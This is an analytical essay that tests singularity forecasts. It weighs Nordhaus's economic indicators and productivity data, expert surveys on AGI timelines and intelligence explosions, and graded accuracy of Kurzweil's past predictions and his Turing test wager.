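Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, went further than Nordhaus and expected growth to stay slow. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed ordinary life, and each could do so only once. He estimated that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Computers had produced one burst of faster growth, from the mid-1990s to 2004. Gordon also expected ageing, debt, inequality and stalled progress in education to hold growth back, and forecast that output per hour would rise by 1.2% a year until 2040.

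Gordon's history is good evidence against the view that progress in chips automatically means progress everywhere. It is weaker as a forecast, because past inventions can't establish what future ones will do. In 2020 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson bet Gordon $400 that US productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year during the decade. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. Gordon can win only if growth averages about 1% a year or less from now until the end of 2029.

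A longer record also suggests that growth can speed up. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years, and in his central projection output became infinite around 2047. He did not take that literally, and growth since the 1970s has been slower than the curve implies. The usual explanation for the earlier acceleration is that more food supported more people, who had more ideas, including about how to grow food. That loop broke when families grew richer and began to have fewer children. AI that did research could restore it, if the returns to research were high enough.

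### How much warning the data would give

The main reply to Nordhaus is that economic data lag behind technology and might show nothing until shortly before a break. Computers had been spreading for decades when the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the mid-1990s. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who think that an AI boom may have begun in the same way and will "only become clear in retrospect". In *The AI Moment?*, the bank's president, Daly (2026), likewise argued that transformations take time and that policymakers should look for early signs.

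But the boom of the 1990s raised productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 3%. A repeat would prove Gordon wrong, but growth would still be far below 20%. A lag could explain why human-level AI has no visible effects when it arrives, but it is also a problem for Kurzweil, because his third claim is about those effects and slow adoption would delay them.

Nordhaus's own model implies decades of warning. The table shows his example, which starts with growth of 2.5% and a 20% share for information capital. Times are in years before growth reaches 20%.

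| Years before the singularity | Growth rate | Information capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4% | 33% |
| 40 | 6% | 45% |
| 20 | 10% | 61% |
| 0 | 20% | 78% |

On this path, a singularity in 2045 would have required growth of about 10% in 2025. The US economy grew by about 2%.

A defender of Kurzweil can make the warning much shorter by changing the numbers. If information capital improves 2.7-fold each year instead of by 10%, and starts with only 2.4% of income, growth rises from 2.5% to 20% in 11 years. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen faster than that, though the price of most information capital has not.

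The value of σ may change too. Nordhaus estimated how people responded to cheaper telephones, cameras and computers, none of which could do a person's intellectual work. Human-level AI could, by definition, so past data are a poor guide to how readily employers would use it in place of people. This is the best reason to doubt his tests as a forecast, though it doesn't show when a singularity would happen and it applies less to physical work. Nordhaus remarked that a singularity would need AI that could not only play chess but also change flat tyres and read bedtime stories to children.

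### The tests in 2026

Productivity has improved since Nordhaus wrote, but not by enough to count as acceleration. According to The Tribune, output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The average since 2019 is well above the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019, but Quartz (2026) notes that it roughly matches the average since 1947. Nordhaus used a broader measure that also accounts for capital. For the nearest current equivalent, total factor productivity, CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports growth of only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment. One year's figure is unreliable, but it does not support the idea of a takeoff.

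AI does not explain much of the improvement either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that the improvement mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, and finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, finds that industries that had adopted more AI grew faster, but that a few industries accounted for most of the national gain and AI adoption explained little of it.

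Capital's share of income is still rising, the clearest movement in the direction Nordhaus described. Workers received 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947, which leaves 47% for capital. For the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of US income. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, though, capital's share in the business sector would reach 80% only in the late 2090s, almost the same date as before. Reaching 80% by 2045 would require it to rise more than three times as fast.

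The economy still fails the price test, partly because of AI. Prices should fall faster as a singularity approaches, but Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised memory chip prices and that software has also become more expensive. Wages also show no sign of a singularity. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, although that figure adjusts for consumer prices, which Nordhaus did not use.

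### Data centres and GDP

Investment in information capital has changed most. US companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make the buildout larger, relative to the economy, than the country's railway or electrification booms. Nordhaus's test of information capital's share would therefore probably give a more positive result than in 2015. However, some of this spending may be replacing other investment, since private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

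The AI boom's effect on output is much smaller than the spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate that data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the total was 0.6%. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

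Furman had drawn attention a year earlier with a much more dramatic estimate, that the economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). He removed the investment without also removing the related imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) describes estimates of AI's share of growth in 2025 that range from 92% to zero, largely because economists treat imports differently.

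All these figures measure the effect of building and equipping data centres, which would raise GDP for a while even if the computers produced nothing useful. A singularity depends on what the computers produce. Furman left that output out of the simulation, and described the signs of higher productivity so far as "debatable and not large".

### Slow adoption

A survey of executives suggests one reason AI has changed the economy so little when it can already do so much. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms' use of AI was "widespread but shallow", and that measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

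Electricity followed a similar course. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Kurzweil allows sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, less than half the time factories took to see large gains from electricity.

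In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of AI, too, to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the technology. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

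Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect a superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials would cause delay but treat this as a problem to work on, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. They don't say how long the delay would last.

A superintelligence could find ways around slow institutions in some fields. A new company that runs on AI can compete with an old one that refuses to change, and software firms face few physical obstacles. But a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years no matter who designs it, and a legislature can keep a rule that everyone knows is inefficient. Such activities are the handicrafts in Nordhaus's terms. If people can't easily replace them with something faster, they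 will take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, and will limit the growth of the whole economy.

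## What AI researchers said when surveyed

Nordhaus looked for a singularity in economic data, but newspapers more often asked AI researchers what they expected. The New York Times reporter John Markoff summarized their answer in the headline of his 2016 article, *When Is the Singularity? Probably Not in Your Lifetime*. He wrote it three weeks after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to correct what he saw as the misconception that computers would surpass people within many readers' lifetimes.

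Markoff wrote, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers "still discount" the idea of an intelligence explosion and that a "vast majority" of them were sceptical about the singularity. He made familiar arguments about the brain, Moore's law and broken promises, including a 1958 report in his own newspaper that the US Navy would build a thinking machine in about a year for $100,000. He also conflated doubt that machines will soon match people with doubt that they would then rapidly surpass them. The people who ran surveys usually asked about the two separately.

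### When machines will match people

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports polls of four groups, taken in 2012 and 2013, that Markoff could have cited. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 or 30 years after that.

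| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Far beyond people within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
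| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The second group, who attended conferences about building such machines, supplied 42% of the answers and strongly influenced the overall date of 2040. The other three groups gave dates around 2050.

Markoff's headline would have fitted expert opinion well ten years earlier. Müller and Bostrom also published answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. Of 123 people there, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

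Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of such polls and organised his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the AAAI, the main American association for AI, sent a single question to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. It had honoured these fellows for long and significant contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

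Etzioni concluded that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that he had not asked the experts about threats. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked, and that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to him saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Russell, who worried about superintelligence, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Dafoe suggested that the same data could have been headlined as 75% of experts thinking superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but did not answer the complaint about his question.

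The two sets of results are consistent on timing. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence later would also have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. That answer covers every date after 2041, including Kurzweil's 2045. The poll therefore shows that few fellows expected superintelligence by 2041, but it doesn't show what they thought of Kurzweil's date.

The first large survey began a month after Markoff's article. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined forecast gave a 10%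 chance of this by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Toby Walsh put nearly the same question to other experts in 2017 and got median dates of 2061 from AI researchers and 2065 from roboticists.

Going by these answers, Markoff's headline was right for a 60-year-old reader but wrong for a 20-year-old, who could expect to live until about 2075. An American of average age had a roughly even chance of living to see it happen.

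### Whether machines would then race ahead

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up further improvements, and within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster".

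| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument unlikely to be right, and 29% thought it likely. Sceptics were the larger group, but they were far from the "vast majority" that Markoff described.

The argument says only that the loop "could" have this effect, which probably made it easier to agree with. Researchers were more doubtful about a definite outcome. When asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them, they gave a median answer of 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Müller and Bostrom had also found a median of 10% for a two-year period. Markoff was therefore right that most researchers doubted a hard takeoff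 of the kind Vinge described.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would far surpass people within thirty years of reaching human level was 50% in the survey by Grace and colleagues and 75% in the earlier polls. Kurzweil expects sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, but both teams asked only about periods of two and thirty years.

### Tasks, jobs and the form of the question

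Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every job. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 for tasks and about 2136 for jobs. This gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Most oddly, respondents expected machines to do every task, including AI research, in 45 years, but expected their own job of AI researcher to last between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

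Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know why people asked about jobs gave different dates from people asked about tasks. One possibility is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all jobs, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think harder about what machines find difficult. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

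A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, and the others gave the chance for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead. The two versions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first produced an estimate of 17 years and the second 34. Grace and colleagues average them. A journalist could have cited the same survey to call the singularity either near or distant.

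### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom's averages left out some of the strongest sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They also excluded the 4% of respondents who said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. They pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then responded, too few to show whether the rest expected later dates.

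Grace and colleagues took more care, and did not reveal the subject in their invitation. Those who ignored it had more citations and more years in the field, on average, than those who answered. This probably made little difference, since neither citations nor seniority predicted respondents' dates. Where respondents had taken their first degree mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. A reporter who talked mainly to researchers with American degrees would have heard much later dates than from the field as a whole.

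*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns of the opposite bias, since people who choose to work on AI may be too hopeful about it. No expert has a record of correct AGI predictions by which to be judged, either.

### The spread behind a median

Researchers disagreed much more than the single date quoted in newspapers suggests. In Müller and Bostrom's polls, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people chose very distant years on a form that allowed any year up to 5000.

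Grace and colleagues combine answers differently. They fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher sees a 50% chance of human-level AI within 10 years and another sees a 50% chance within 80, and each thinks the chance of it arriving is the same every year until it does. The average of their curves reaches 50% after 24 years. The first researcher puts the chance of human-level AI by then at 81%, and the second puts it at 19%. The combined date is a fair summary of the two forecasts, although it is not the 50% date that either researcher gave.

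### From 2061 to 2042

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, kept the main questions nearly the same, so readers can follow the dates over time. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth round, which Grace's group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey year | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all jobs |
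|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 19 years earlier, and nearly all of that shift came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The expected wait from the time of each survey fell from 45 years to 18. The later surveys covered more conferences, but this does not explain the change, because in 2023 researchers who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the other respondents.

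The large drop in 2023 looks more like a change of mood than a careful recalculation. Forecasts for 32 specific abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year closer on average, while the forecast for when AI could do all tasks moved thirteen years closer. By 2024, that date was 15 to 25 years away, the range Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters favour whatever year they are writing in.

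But the newest date may also be too late. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its invitees from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

ChatGPT led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner, but it hardly changed their views on an intelligence explosion, in which AI would then improve itself much faster. In 2022 and 2023 the median answer about the argument for an explosion was still "about even", and the median chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after matching them was still 10%. The median chance that this would happen within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%.

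### Polls in 2025 and 2026

The newest large panel gives a later date than Grace's survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a poll from April and May 2026 of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047.

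The even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that it arrives this century. Given an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what machines can do. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute itself had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers pointed out that people had been asked in an early question to predict other panelists' answers.

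These experts may also have underestimated how fast AI was improving. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

A smaller poll in October 2026 produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written about AI. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The middle respondent expected it between 2029 and 2031, close to Kurzweil's date. Only 12.7% thought superintelligence was more than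 25 years away, compared with 67.5% of the fellows Etzioni surveyed in 2016.

The poll had so few respondents that chance alone could shift these figures by up to ten percentage points, and it may have attracted people with strong views. It is still useful on the separate question of whether AGI needs new ideas. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 researchers told the AAAI in March 2025 that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People can hold this view and still expect AGI soon, although sceptics can easily read it as a prediction that AGI is distant. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought that it existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views.

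Experts still disagree about what will happen when AI does AI research. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. This threefold acceleration would be far smaller than the tenfold one Grace asked about. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, also found disagreement. Its organisers chose people for their range of opinions, so the study can explain the arguments but not show how many researchers accept each one.

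### Hassabis, Legg and the case for "not near"

Two founders of Google DeepMind now expect AGI about when Kurzweil did. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. On 25 November Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Both men have a stake in being believed, because their company sells AI and competes for investment and staff, but they also see systems that outsiders do not. Legg had already named 2028 as his even-odds year in 2011, before the current boom. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the previous 18 months company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

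Surveys of many researchers are a better guide to what the field thinks. A straight line between the dates each group gave for a 10% and a 50% chance of human-level AI gives a rough estimate of how likely that group thought it was by each of Kurzweil's two years. The surveys define human-level AI differently, so the rows are only loosely comparable.

| Group | By 2029 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited AI authors, 2013 | 18% | 42% |
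| Machine-learning authors, 2016 | 14% | 32% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2022 | 10% | 31% |
| AI authors, 2023 | 14% | 46% |
| AI authors, 2024 | | Over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Under 20% | About 31% |

Expert opinion in 2016 gave good support for doubting that human-level AI would exist by 2029, but weaker support for doubting that it would exist by 2045, since the combined forecast gave it about a one-in-three chance by then. A singularity by 2045 had to be less likely, because it would also require a great deal of change after human-level AI. Markoff could fairly have written that most researchers expected a long wait and doubted a sudden takeoff, but not that they rejected the intelligence explosion.

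In some surveys, researchers consider human-level AI by 2029 unlikely, but the large surveys are old or use demanding definitions, and the newest small poll suggests the opposite. Researchers are almost evenly split on whether it will arrive by 2045. "Not near" is no longer a safe summary of their views on human-level AI. It is still a reasonable description of their doubts about a takeoff within two years, though Grace's published medians on that question come from 2023, before AI did much AI research.

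## Kurzweil's dated predictions against what happened

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to check his record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed. In March 2026 he was still claiming that 86% of his forecasts come true, according to *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Independent graders have put the figure at half that or less.

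### Grading the 1999 book

The 86% comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), where Kurzweil grades his predictions for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he calls 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years. He marks 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. In January of the same year, he had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and given himself 94%.

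The science journalist John Rennie discussed that first count in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and complained that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to build into clothes and would write images directly onto the retina. Smartphones make this roughly true if "disappear" only means that small devices take over some of a computer's jobs. But Rennie pointed out that people could already buy smartphones in 2005, so by that definition the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it.

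Rennie chose which predictions to discuss, and Kurzweil complained, with some justification, that critics quote a handful of misses and ignore everything else. Stuart Armstrong, who also studied the timing of AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, had volunteers grade the whole set instead. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, chose which statements to grade. Armstrong published both sets of results in January 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and in 2020 he had 34 volunteers grade the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for the 2019 predictions.

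| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong allowed two extra years, so a prediction for 2009 could come true as late as 2011, and he told volunteers not to mark a statement down for being obvious. But he also told them to give no benefit of the doubt, and to judge each statement by what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a word such as "routinely". Kurzweil usually took the most favourable meaning the words allowed, which explains much of the gap between his score and theirs.

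The graders also disagreed with one another. For the 2019 predictions, their marks had an average standard deviation of 0.97 points on the five-point scale, where full agreement would give zero and evenly spread marks about 1.4. They unanimously rejected five statements outright, mostly about virtual reality, such as the claim that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. They knew whose predictions they were grading, which may have influenced them, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 86% and 42%.

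A score of 42% may still be good. Armstrong thought it far better than chance, and the journal article *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's grading of them very inaccurate. But nobody can say what score chance would have produced, because nobody asked other forecasters to describe 2009 in the same detail. Readers who discussed the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* also noticed that many of the predictions were likely to be right or wrong together. Someone who expects faster chips can make one prediction about laptops and another about supercomputers, and score twice for the same insight.

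One of those readers thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. By 2019 people could use speech recognition and translation apps in ordinary conversation, roughly as he had predicted, but chips were still made of silicon, not carbon nanotubes. Nobody has measured this difference in accuracy. If it is real, it is a reason to trust his forecast for AI more than his forecasts for medicine and nanotechnology.

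### How wording changes the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would conduct "at least half of all transactions" online, and he marks this as correct. His main evidence is the foreign exchange market, where banks traded more than $3 trillion a day, almost all of it electronically. Measured by value, he is clearly right. But a reader in 1999 would probably have thought of shopping, and Americans made only about 4% of their retail purchases online in 2009. Kurzweil did not specify how to measure transactions, so either verdict is defensible, but Armstrong's rule against giving the benefit of the doubt would favour marking the prediction wrong.

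Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", connected by a local network. In his assessment, he marks this prediction as essentially correct. He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera and a music player in their pockets and a laptop and a printer in front of them, which makes about five devices. He gets close to a dozen by noting that many devices contain more than one computer, and expects to pass a dozen soon by counting each processor core as a computer. Rennie asked how many people carried a dozen computers even on a generous definition, and how many of those were connected to anything apart from a phone and its earpiece.

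A similar prediction, that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, holds up better. Kurzweil cites an estimate of about 30 per home and adds roughly three dozen for a car. The total is 66 with one car, but American households owned nearly two on average, which brings it to almost 100. The prediction is about right if cars count as part of the household, but otherwise it is too high by a factor of three.

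Some predictions include qualifications that make them hard to disprove. Kurzweil expected ten years of "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" before 2009, "despite occasional corrections". The decade ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. He marks the prediction as correct because output grew in every year except 2009, when it fell by 2.4%. By his own table, output per person rose by less than 1% a year over the decade. He could have called almost any recession a correction, so it is hard to think of one that would have made him mark the prediction wrong.

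Dividing a passage into statements changes the score too. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would steer cars on long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method split this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed forecast earned half marks. Kurzweil was harder on himself here, treating the passage as a single prediction and marking it wrong, "about ten years off". Ten years later there were still no such roads, although self-driving taxis, steered by onboard computers, had begun to appear.

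### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is much more precise, because he had to agree on terms with an opponent. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with four candidates, one machine and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The people may not use computers to improve their answers, and every candidate may lie about his or her past. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

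- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

This is a hard test even for a perfect imitator. If the judges can only guess, and each names the candidate they rank least human as the machine, each has a one-in-four chance of catching it. The machine then fools at least two judges 84% of the time, but the second condition reduces its chance of passing to 56%, the same chance a fourth person would have in its place.

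The rules also require at least three such trials but do not state how many the machine must pass. A perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member has to settle such details, and its decision could affect the outcome more than another year of progress in AI.

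Nobody has won the bet yet. Kurzweil may call for a test at any time if he pays for it, but in the spring of 2026 he still spoke of a pass as a future event. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he rejected the claim that a chatbot had passed in London that June, and that he expected a long period of dubious announcements.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides the best recent evidence. Its judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instruction to act like a person, 56% of the time. They were not simply guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time. Still, ELIZA's success in nearly a quarter of the conversations suggests that the test was easy. Each conversation lasted five minutes, whereas an interview under the bet's rules lasts two hours,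 which gives a judge time to return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and set tasks at which a machine might be suspiciously good.

Jones and Bergen tested 284 people, who each completed eight rounds. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test language models as judges, participants who said they knew a lot about such models, or used chatbots often, were not consistently better at spotting one. This is mildly encouraging for Kurzweil because it suggests that well-informed judges may not be much harder to fool. Later experiments varied the conditions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass, in a Finnish-language test held in May 2026, though only 36 people completed it. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions and tried to identify one another. The people sometimes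 mistook models for humans but could often tell them apart.

The philosopher William Rapaport, in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), distinguishes whether language models have passed the Turing test from whether passing would make them intelligent. Only the first question matters for the bet. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about a pass under these exact rules, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. By October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 people was 85%. That seems reasonable as a judgment of the machine's ability, but a little high given how much depends on the committee and on luck.

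### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil could win the bet without being right about human-level AI. In the 2026 interview reported by РИА Новости, he calls the Turing test only the beginning and describes AGI as a computer that can do any job better and faster than people. Models in late 2026 do some very difficult intellectual work but still struggle with open-ended research, so they do not meet that standard, with three years left until his 2029 date.

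Kurzweil has also allowed for some delay. He told The Observer in June 2024 that AI might need a few years after 2029 to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. In 2010 he argued that if a machine passed the Turing test in 2033, he would lose his money but his vision would still be "essentially correct". This standard is too generous for judging a dated prediction, because it lets him extend the deadline, but it is fair for comparing him with his critics. Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference, held after he first named 2029, thought such a machine would take a hundred years, so an error of four years would be far smaller than theirs.

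The forecast therefore remains unresolved, but it looks far more plausible than it did to most of his critics between 2014 and 2018. Several heads of AI companies now give similar dates, though researchers in large surveys still give later ones. Kurzweil thinks he may have been too cautious, according to *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, a May 2026 article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación.

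### Longevity and nanotechnology

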